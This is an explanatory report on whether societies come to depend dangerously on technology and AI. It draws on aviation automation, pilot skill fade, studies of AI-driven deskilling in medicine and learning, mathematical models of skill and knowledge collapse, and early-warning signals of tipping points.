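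The surplus averages 125 crashes a month. In the five earlier years, the largest deviation from the average was typically about 115, so a single month with a surplus of 125 would have been only mildly unusual. Gigerenzer's evidence is that all twelve months were above the baseline and that the surplus disappeared when driving returned to normal. He acknowledges that a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

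*Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009) disputes the effect. It reanalysed the first three months after the attacks and found no significant national increase in driving or road deaths. It did find more deaths in the Northeast, along with more fatal accidents involving alcohol or drugs, and attributed these to stress among people living close to the attacks. Its finding on driving is weak because it rests partly on a comparison of nine monthly totals, too few to detect a moderate increase reliably. Driving also increased most in states with many miles of highway per inhabitant, which is consistent with people driving instead of flying. Estimates that control for weather and long-term trends go as high as 2,300 deaths. The effect probably occurred, but the figure of 1,595 deaths is best treated as a rough estimate.

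Some travellers may have stopped flying to avoid the new security queues rather than another attack. Their motive makes no difference to the question of dependence, since the danger came from driving instead. According to Gigerenzer, driving 12 miles is about as deadly as taking a non-stop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. People who fly such distances and would find it hard to stop depend on aviation, and they are right to prefer flying to driving.

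After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards also avoided the trains, but only for two months. They did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer suggests that this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and more experience of terrorism. In London, people used the Underground less after the bombings of July 2005, and *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) links this to a rise in cycling accidents. The harm of giving up a technology therefore depends heavily on what people use instead. If a hospital switched off its scan reader after a scandal, delays could kill more patients than the machine's errors had, unless the hospital still had people who could read the scans.

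### Pilots as the fallback

When an airliner's automation fails, the crew has to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why this arrangement is fragile. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch a machine that almost never fails, which people do badly after about half an hour. The operator also has to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than routine operation, but that skill fades without routine operation to maintain it.

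Bainbridge also noticed that the problem stays hidden during the first generation of supervisors, because they learned the job by hand and have skills that their successors will never acquire. In the hospital, supervision of the scan reader would look adequate for as long as the older radiologists were doing it. Her last irony is that the automated systems that work best, and so need people least often, may require the largest investment in training people.

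Air France flight 447 is the accident people cite most often when discussing reliance on automation. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the speed. The aircraft was still flying normally, and holding its attitude and engine power steady would have kept it flying safely. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled, and fell into the Atlantic about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

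According to France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, valid speed readings had returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. They had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, where it responds differently. The stall warning made matters worse because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the reading, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response.

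This fits Bainbridge's account, but one accident cannot show how much faded skills contributed. The probes were prone to icing, and Air France had begun to replace them. The warning was also confusing. Other crews had met the same fault in this type of aircraft and flown on safely.

The Air France 447 accident also does not show that pilots would be safer with less automation. The aircraft, an A330, belongs to what Airbus calls the fourth generation of jets, in which computers normally stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, fatal accidents from loss of control are 91% rarer in this generation than in the one before, with none in the decade to 2025. Fatal accidents of all kinds averaged 0.04 per million flights over ten years for the fourth generation and 0.14 for the third. If the aircraft accounted for the whole difference,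 the newer design would prevent about two fatal accidents in a year of 21 million flights. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since it built most of the newer aircraft, and airlines that buy new jets may be safer in other ways. But even a third of that benefit would outweigh an occasional accident like Air France 447.

### Which skills fade

Measuring pilots' skills directly is harder than counting crashes. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The conditions ranged from the automation flying the aircraft to the pilots flying it by hand from the basic instruments. The researchers graded the pilots' flying and asked them during the flight what they were thinking about.

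The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered from the flight more often while the automation was working tended to do worse on these tasks. Casner told Inside Science that automation creates new ways for pilots to make mistakes when they do not understand what the machine is doing. Research in the 1970s had already found that pilots returning from a break kept their motor skills better than their ability to carry out procedures from memory.

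Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, are less reassuring about manual flying skills. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, fly a landing approach manually without the usual computed guidance, and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings because they fly only a few times a month, strayed further. Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul predicted their performance better than anything else did. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or the time since flight school, so a captain with thousands of hours can be out of practice without it showing in his logbook.

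The results are compatible if precision fades before basic control does. Casner and colleagues looked for errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas Haslbeck and Hörmann measured fine deviations, which may be harmless on an ordinary day. Casner's sample was also small. Both studies compare pilots at a single point in time rather than following the same people as their skills decline, and neither identifies a level of practice below which skill collapses. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and found that their performance fell short of the standard their licence requires.

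In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because its analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It issued a second alert in 2017 and longer guidance in 2022. These are only recommendations, and airlines have reasons to ignore them on any given day, because the autopilot saves fuel and flies more smoothly. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots also avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the software that monitors flight data for deviations. This monitoring makes each flight a little safer, but it discourages pilots from practising the skills they need when the autopilot fails.

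Even so, airlines maintain their human fallback far better than the hospital does. They put two pilots in every cockpit and have them regularly use simulators to rehearse failures that most of them will never meet. Airlines do this because regulators insist on it and their competitors have to pay for it too. Whether relying on AI erodes skills in medicine and other fields is a separate question with its own evidence.

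### How far the comparison with AI goes

Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, and this was tolerable because each crash did limited damage. The deadliest accident in its history, a collision of two Boeing 747s on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people but left the rest of the world's airliners flying. In many uses of AI, a single error also does limited damage. A misread scan, for example, harms one patient. But the same misreading can occur in every hospital that uses the software, and if AI systems ran supply chains or military command, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, one failure could kill so many people or damage institutions so badly that society could not calmly investigate it and learn from it.

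Airlines could do without the 737 MAX because they had other aircraft. If every airliner had used the same flight-control software, regulators would have faced the same choice as in April 2010, but for 20 months instead of six days. Companies often build competing AI products on the same underlying model, so an AI product can be harder to separate from its rivals than an aircraft is. Two hospitals may buy from different suppliers and still use the same model without knowing it. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall all the copies.

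The difference in speed is clearest in certification. To be 95% confident that a serious failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million uses without one. Fourth-generation jets have made 293 million flights since 1988, and their designs changed slowly and under supervision. A popular AI system may reach 3 million uses in days, but if the supplier replaces the model every few months, evidence about the old version only partly applies to the new one. Slow certification can fail too, as the 737 MAX shows. Boeing revised an old design over several years, its own employees did part of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and MCAS still passed despite its flaws.

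AI has the advantage over aviation that its faults can be fixed faster. Air France had to fit new probes to its aircraft one at a time and had not yet reached the one that crashed. A software supplier can correct every copy in a day if someone has found the fault.

AI failures may be harder to detect than air crashes. An airliner cannot crash unnoticed, and it leaves wreckage and recorders for investigators with legal powers to examine. If an AI system that reads scans misses a tumour, the patient may die three years later, and nobody may ever connect the death with the scan. Some laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but no treaty obliges states to investigate AI failures as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention obliges them to investigate air crashes. Institutions to investigate AI failures could be built, as they were for aviation. Their investigators would still have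 less evidence than air crash investigators do, unless hospitals and other users kept records detailed enough to reconstruct what the system did and what happened afterwards.

### Failures that happen together

Air France 447 carried three sets of speed probes, so that two would still work if one failed. All three had the same design and flew through the same ice, and they failed within moments of each other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several systems because they share a component, a supplier or operating conditions.

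Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have an AI system that is down on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 systems are down on any given day, and more than 25 would be down less than once in a century. If instead all the systems use one model from one data centre, and every failure comes from there, each system is still down on 1% of days, but all 1,000 are down on the same three or four days a year.

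| | Independent failures | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of systems down per day | 10 | 10 |
| Days with no system down | about one in 60 years | about 361 a year |
| Days with all 1,000 down | practically never | 3 or 4 a year |
| Teams of human readers needed as cover | 25 | 1,000 |

In the first case, 25 travelling teams could cover the whole country, or the hospitals could send their scans to a neighbour. In the second, every hospital would need its own team, which would have to stay in practice despite having nothing to do on the other 361 days. No hospital could tell from its own record which case it is in, because availability is 99% either way.

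Real systems probably have both independent and shared failures. Suppose that nine-tenths of each system's failures are independent and one-tenth come from the shared model. All 1,000 systems would then fail on the same day about once in 2.7 years. There is a nearly 50% chance that this doesn't happen in the first two years, and by then a ministry might have concluded that 25 teams are enough and let the other readers go.

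Failures in aviation have mostly been independent of one another. An engine failure over Chicago does not make one over Delhi more likely, which is a large part of why airlines can depend on aircraft that occasionally fail. The ash cloud was an exception, and satellite navigation may be becoming another, since so many aircraft rely on the same signals. According to IATA, reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of false position signals rose by 193%. Airliners carry other means of navigation for this reason, and crews have to be able to use them.

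Buyers of AI systems would have to find out how independent their backups are. A hospital that plans to send its scans to a neighbouring hospital when its own system fails needs to know which model that hospital uses.

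## Does relying on AI erode the skills needed to do without it, and is there a threshold?

The hospital in the example could run short of human readers because its older radiologists lose the skill or because its juniors never acquire it. If the hospital tries to go back to human readers, the older radiologists may need only a refresher, since people usually keep part of a skill they have lost. The juniors would need full training from someone who still has the skill.

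*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption mostly record how people use the skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether the next generation is developing its own. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups and over short periods. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

### Doctors who already had the skill

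The best-known evidence that people lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. Doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it, and the researchers compared those from the first three months after its introduction with colonoscopies from the three months before.

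The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 19 experienced doctors, working without AI, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences (odds ratio 0.69, where 1 would mean no change). But patients and doctors were not randomly assigned, so changes in the patients, the season or some other trend could have contributed to the drop. All the centres were also in one country. The review found no other study with direct evidence on the question.

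A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

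| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The part of their gain that the inexperienced doctors seem to have kept is mostly an artefact. Three of them, all with low detection rates from the start, did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. After adjustment for who did the examinations, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first is 1.03 for the inexperienced doctors and 0.93 for the experienced ones (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The trial's results are compatible with a modest loss among experienced doctors, but not with a lasting one as large as the Polish estimate.

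Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when they were measured, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may be a habit of looking less carefully that fades once doctors stop using AI. A less reassuring explanation is that the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it, and so had little opportunity to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after doctors began using AI, though continued improvement in the doctors' skills could have hidden a loss.

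The evidence on doctors consists of one worrying result and two that do not confirm it. None of them covers doctors who have worked with AI for ten years or who no longer do any examinations without it.

### Students and programmers who had yet to learn

The evidence on people who are still learning is stronger, because researchers assigned them to AI at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answers.

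KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, but scored 17% lower on a later test without AI. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group and did about as well on the test.

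The tutor version removed most of the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those who used a textbook, despite their very high practice scores. A teacher who saw only those scores would have judged both AI groups to be ahead. The experiment covered one school and a small part of one subject, and it did not test whether students forgot what they already knew. Students who scored lower did so because they had learned less in those sessions.

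*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among adults. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants and so had no commercial reason to welcome the result. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution to either task. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

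The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. It was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is what a person supervising an AI programmer has to do. The programmers with AI were about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be chance. Some of them spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

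Shen and Tamkin found from screen recordings that results varied with how people used the assistant. Those who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Those who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups were small and people chose their own way of working, so the 86% may reflect the kind of person who asks such questions. Of the 52 participants, 29 had been writing code for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) calls the group mostly junior. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would have closed with a few weeks of use.

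Later studies mostly report similar results. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which do more of the work than a chat assistant, raise productivity but harm understanding. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people could request simulated AI help with logic puzzles between two tests taken without it. They asked more often when asking cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

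*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) analysed the records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. A style of practice that may indicate AI use was associated with slower improvement, except among people who had qualified for elite contests where AI is forbidden. Qualification may select for people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it. These are correlations, but they suggest that the same tool can affect two learners in opposite ways.

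An older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm to beginners who had learned with an AI code generator. They did as well without it as those who had never used it, and slightly better a week later, although that difference could be chance. After each task with the generator, they had to practise modifying code by hand.

AI use can therefore harm learning, but the harm depends on whether the learner still does the thinking. None of these studies can locate a threshold, because each compares people who used AI with people who did not, or used it less. To find one, researchers would have to test many levels of AI use and follow people for years. Until then, the case for a threshold rests on mathematical models.

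### A model with two stable states

In the model by Park and colleagues, H is human capability, from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. K is the capability of the AI on the same scale. Two equations describe how H and D change over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the equation for capability, the term with α represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster if they already know something (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε represents what education can teach someone who starts from nothing. The term with β represents forgetting, which is faster the more people delegate.

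In the equation for delegation, the term with γ makes people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. The term with δ represents social pressure to delegate because others do. The factors D and 1 − D keep the share between 0 and 1.

If people are fully competent and delegate almost nothing, an AI with K below 1 is worse than they are, so they have no reason to delegate more, and practice maintains their skill. If they delegate everything and have lost the skill, the AI is far better than they are, so they keep delegating and don't get the practice they need to improve. Both states are self-sustaining. There is a boundary between them, and the side a population starts on determines which state it ends up in.

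In Park and colleagues' baseline, γ and δ are both 0.5, so delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H. Suppose the hospital's readers are at 0.90 and the AI is at 0.85. If the readers delegate less than 5% of their scans, delegation shrinks. Above 5%, social pressure outweighs their advantage over the AI, and delegation grows even though the readers are still better.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people who follow these rules with some randomness. With an AI below 0.80, the people's average capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with an AI at 0.85, at 0.16 with one at 0.90, and at 0.05 with one at 0.95. They call the steepest point of this drop, at about 0.85, the critical threshold.

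People kept more skill when the AI was sometimes unavailable, because each failure forced them to practise. With an AI at 0.90 that never failed, capability ended at 0.127. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, capability ended at 0.346, which is 2.7 times as high. Compulsory practice had a similar effect. Making people do 20% of their tasks without AI raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305, which Park and colleagues describe as preserving 92% more.

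That description is accurate, but it makes the result sound better than it is. The simulated people started with a skill level of about 0.8, so under the 20% rule they still lost more than 60% of their skill. To end above 0.5, they had to do 40% of their tasks without AI. Failures also help only if people do the work themselves when the machine is down. In the hospital, they might let the scans wait until the next morning.

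### Where the 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues say that the threshold follows from the form of their equations and that nobody has observed it. They call it "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

Even within the model, the 0.85 threshold depends on more than the AI. In the equations, the state of full competence disappears only when K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower figure to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary. The starting point matters at least as much. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is better than they are on the first day.

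Solving the two equations without randomness confirms this. From that starting point, skill collapses once K exceeds about 0.75. If people start at 0.90 and delegate 5%, it collapses once K exceeds about 0.88. In Park and colleagues' supplement, a population that starts at 0.95 and delegates 2% keeps nearly all its skill until K is close to 1. The simulations also use a parameter for how many kinds of task the AI covers, which the printed equations lack, so the two sets of results may not match exactly. To use the threshold, a regulator would need to know how skilled people are and how much they already delegate, as well as how good the AI is.

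Park and colleagues place real AI systems on the scale by dividing a model's score by that of human experts on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The ratio is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. By this measure, the world crossed the threshold in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. However, GPT-4's bar exam score is disputed, and a lower one would reduce its ratio to 0.83, just below the threshold.

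This crossing is hard to interpret. An exam score does not measure the share of a radiologist's or lawyer's work that a system can do, and Park and colleagues treat their values as upper bounds. The model also has no fixed unit of time, so it does not predict when the collapse should become visible. No one has reported a collapse in professional skill since 2023, but the model's defenders could still say that one is coming.

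### What the data can and cannot support

Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from studies like those above. They calculated each rate from a single measurement of decline, and some of those declines were not forgetting. For example, they converted the 17% gap in the Turkish school into a loss of 4.7% per session, but those students had learned less rather than forgotten more, which corresponds to a weaker learning term in the equations.

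The Polish colonoscopy result converts to a 2% loss of skill per week. At that rate, doctors would lose about 65% of their skill in a year, and an adenoma detection rate of 28% would fall to 10%. The full equations would give a smaller loss, because doctors who still do some examinations without AI keep learning. But Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years.

Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With internet use as a proxy for delegation, their model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores with only three parameters. But many other things changed as internet use rose. The average score in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points over the period, and 17 points of that drop came between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park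 and colleagues accept that such data cannot establish a cause.

The test has a further problem, which the paper does not mention. It used only the equation for capability and took delegation from the internet figures. With delegation fixed, that equation has only one steady state. The model has two stable states only because falling skill leads people to delegate more. The school data do not test that effect, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for a threshold.

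### Centuries, or eight years

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover it. In their supplement, they estimate that going from no skill to half of full competence takes about 2,000 time units, but their sensitivity analysis gives 28 to 78, depending on how much education can help beginners.

The equation for capability supports the lower figures. With delegation at zero, capability takes about 92 units of time to rise from 0 to 0.5, or 78 if it starts at 0.01. Even if learning stayed at its slow initial pace, reaching 0.5 would take only 1,000 units, and in the equation learning speeds up as people gain skill.

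How long this is in years depends on the length of the time unit. The table uses Park and colleagues' baseline rates of learning (0.05 per unit) and forgetting (0.03 per unit). It assumes that people start at 0.8, delegate everything for ten years and then delegate nothing.

| If one unit is | Skill left after ten years | Time to get back to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| a week | almost none | 2.3 years |
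| a month | 0.02 | 8 years |
| a year | 0.59 | 20 years |

All of these times are far shorter than centuries. With monthly units, people regain the skill somewhat faster than they lost it. The model's equation for delegation traps them because the AI remains better than they are while they relearn. They would go straight back to it unless something kept them from using it for the whole eight years. For the hospital, retraining would be less difficult than accepting eight years of slower and worse readings while a good machine stood idle.

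### If the freed time builds other skills

One objection is that people who stop doing one task can get better at another. Radiologists who no longer read routine scans might improve at difficult cases or at talking to patients, and their overall skill might grow.

Park and colleagues tested this by giving the simulated people two skills and a limited amount of time. When AI took over one skill and people put all the time they saved into the other, their average capability rose slightly above what it would have been without AI. When AI became good at both, both skills collapsed. Park and colleagues conclude that moving to other skills delays the loss but does not prevent it.

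The reply is weaker than it sounds, because the model includes only two skills, so people have no third one to move to. The model therefore assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether people will always find work that AI does badly. But the objection also overlooks that if only the AI can read scans, the hospital depends on it just as much even when its radiologists have become excellent at talking to patients.

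### When shared knowledge runs down

A second model addresses a different concern, and its threshold depends on a condition. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to understand both the disease and her patient. She makes the effort to work out a case because it teaches her about the patient. Her work also adds a little to what the profession knows, but she doesn't take this into account because the benefit goes to others.

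In their model, AI supplies only advice about the particular case. The better the advice, the less effort people make, and the less they add to general knowledge. General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and treatments appear. If X is the stock of general knowledge, it changes from one generation to the next according to

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λIeₜ) + Σ².

Here e is the effort each person makes, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast knowledge goes out of date. Advice about a particular case is worthless to someone with no general knowledge, so people make less effort as the stock of general knowledge shrinks. Less effort then adds less to the stock, which completes the feedback loop.

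Whether relying on AI leads to a threshold depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Economists measure this response by an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the reward falls by 10%, effort falls by 19% with an elasticity of 2 and by 41% with an elasticity of 5.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that the critical value of the elasticity is 4. When the stock of knowledge is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, so half the stock needs a quarter of the effort. With an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts the effort people actually make to an eighth, which is less than the quarter needed, so the stock shrinks further. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a half, which is more than needed, so the stock recovers.

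Below 4, the model has no tipping point. More accurate AI gradually lowers the stock of knowledge, and people end up worse off if the AI becomes accurate enough, but making it less accurate would bring the knowledge back. Above 4, the model has two stable states, one with a large stock of general knowledge and one with none. Once the AI's accuracy passes a critical level, the high-knowledge state disappears, and knowledge declines towards zero whatever its starting level.

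In this model, the tipping point comes before the point of no return. After AI's accuracy passes the critical level, the stock of knowledge takes time to run down. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that a government could still rescue that knowledge by suppressing AI advice completely until the stock had recovered, then permitting the advice with a permanent limit on its accuracy. This works only if the stock is still above a certain minimum, because below that, knowledge keeps shrinking even if nobody uses AI.

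The limit would be hard to set. Acemoglu and colleagues emphasise that the AI accuracy that makes people best off is below the tipping point at which knowledge collapses. But when very many people pool their knowledge, the best accuracy is a fixed fraction of the tipping point, and by their formula that fraction is above 80% wherever a tipping point exists. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy but overestimated the tipping point by a quarter would therefore go past it.

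Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical, and they do not estimate the elasticity. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) lists this among its main criticisms, as well as their assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate the second criticism. If AI adds some general knowledge of its own, as it can in fields where a computer can check the answer, the stock no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. In the hospital example, this would leave out the older radiologists who teach the juniors. Robbins argues that more realistic generations would change which states are stable.

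The evidence for the model so far concerns only its first step, the prediction that people contribute less. People have shared about 25% less on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, since they began to ask AI instead. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the elasticity is 2 or 6. The elasticity probably differs between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory years of training keep doctors' effort from falling very far, which makes a tipping point less likely in medicine than in occupations where people choose how much to learn.

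## Do systems give a measurable warning before they tip?

The models of lost skill and shrinking knowledge can both contain thresholds, but nobody has measured the quantities that would locate them. Ecologists and climate scientists have spent about twenty years developing a method to detect an approaching threshold without those quantities. It relies on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears certain kinds of tipping point. Park and colleagues suggest applying the method to AI by monitoring measures of human skill for slower recovery and growing variation, which might show that a population is nearing the threshold they describe.

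### Why recovery slows down

Suppose a hospital's radiologists normally read almost every scan themselves. In a week when several of them are ill, the others hand an extra 10% of the scans to the machine without checking its results. Afterwards, pressures such as a manager's objections or their own distrust of the machine bring them back to their routine. If these pressures are strong, most of the extra delegation disappears within a few weeks. As the machine improves, the radiologists have less reason to return to reading the scans themselves, so the extra delegation takes longer to disappear.

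Park and colleagues' equations show how much longer. Near the self-reliant state, people have full skill (H = 1) and delegate almost nothing. If we set H to 1 in the equation for delegation and drop the terms in D², which are tiny when D is small, we get

dD/dt = −γ(1 − K)D,

where K is the capability of the AI and γ is how readily people delegate to a better machine. A small rise in delegation therefore dies away at the rate γ(1 − K), called the return rate. The recovery time is 1 divided by this rate, and after that time about 37% of the disturbance is left.

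People rarely see one clean disturbance followed by a clean recovery, but slower recovery also leaves traces in ordinary data. One is higher autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each reading and the one before. It rises because more of last week's disturbance is still present this week. With a return rate r and readings one time unit apart, it equals e^(−r). The other trace is higher variance. New disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, so they add up, and if their strength stays the same, the variance is inversely proportional to r. With γ = 1, the figures are:

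| AI capability K | Return rate | Recovery time | Autocorrelation | Variance (K = 0.5 counts as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 10 |

At K = 1 the return rate is zero and disturbances no longer die away. Dakos and colleagues advise looking at both traces together, since variance can also grow just because the disturbances have become stronger.

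### Too late, or in the wrong place

In these equations the warning is strongest at K = 1, but Park and colleagues' simulated people lose their skill at a K of about 0.85. The recovery time there is 6.7, a third of its value at K = 0.95. A regulator who waited for recovery to become extremely slow would fail to anticipate the collapse.

Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to random variation. This variation tips people more easily as K rises, because the ridge comes closer. With their baseline settings, the lowest point of the ridge is at 27% delegation when K is 0.5, 9% when K is 0.85, and 3% when K is 0.95. As K rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the typical size of the fluctuations roughly triples while the distance to the ridge shrinks to a ninth. At a K of 0.85, many of the simulated people also start beyond the ridge. A population in that position gives no early warning, because it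 is already moving towards the other state.

The equations also suggest that Park and colleagues would have people monitor the wrong quantity. Near the self-reliant state, how quickly a dip in skill fades depends on how fast people learn. At the baseline learning rate, it takes about 20 time units, whatever the AI's capability. Delegation recovers more slowly as K rises, but with γ = 1 it still recovers faster than skill until K reaches about 0.95, so test scores would mostly show the same slow recovery at K = 0.5 as at K = 0.9. To see the warning in time, someone would have to track how much work people hand over and how quickly they take it back after a busy week.

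### Yeast, lakes and drones

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues popularised the idea in a 2009 review in *Nature*. They proposed that the same signals might precede tipping in ecosystems, the climate and financial markets, because a well becomes shallower before it disappears, whatever the system is made of.

The most convincing evidence comes from experiments in which researchers cause the tipping themselves. Lei Dai and colleagues (2012) brought laboratory populations of yeast close to collapse and found that fluctuations in their density became larger and lasted longer. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the lake with added fish more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

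Michael Pace, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) then tested whether such a warning leaves time to act. They fertilised a lake and stopped when the indicators crossed limits they had set in advance. The algae soon declined, while another lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. This is better evidence than past collapses, because the researchers had to respond to the signal before they knew the outcome. But unlike a hospital board, they knew what was driving the change and could stop it when they chose.

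Outside experiments, early warnings appear to have a good record. Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that had looked for them in real data. Of these, 67.8% reported a warning, 3.4% reported none or the opposite of what they expected, 24.7% had mixed results and 4.8% were inconclusive. Ecology accounted for 43.6% of the papers, health for 22.6%, climate for 14.6%, social sciences for 12% and physical sciences for 7.6%. The few failures were mostly in ecology, with some in climate and health. For indicators used more than once, Dakos and colleagues saw no particular difference in performance between fields.

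The reviewers distrust their own overall figure. Many of the systems were simple or under laboratory control, researchers usually looked for warnings after the event, and journals prefer positive results. The papers also used different statistical tests and different standards for what counts as a warning. The most popular indicators, such as variance and autocorrelation, worked in some cases and failed in others. Indicators designed for one particular system did better, but 44 of the 65 indicators in the review appeared only once, so nobody had tested them on a second case.

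Drones are closer to the technology that people depend on. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) damaged the tip of one propeller on small four-rotor drones by 10% or 15% and recorded the speed of every rotor. They analysed 247 flights of about a minute each, some with intact propellers. These drones consistently lost control at around 30% damage. At 10%, they still followed their course almost as well as intact ones, but the autocorrelation of their rotor speeds had already risen.

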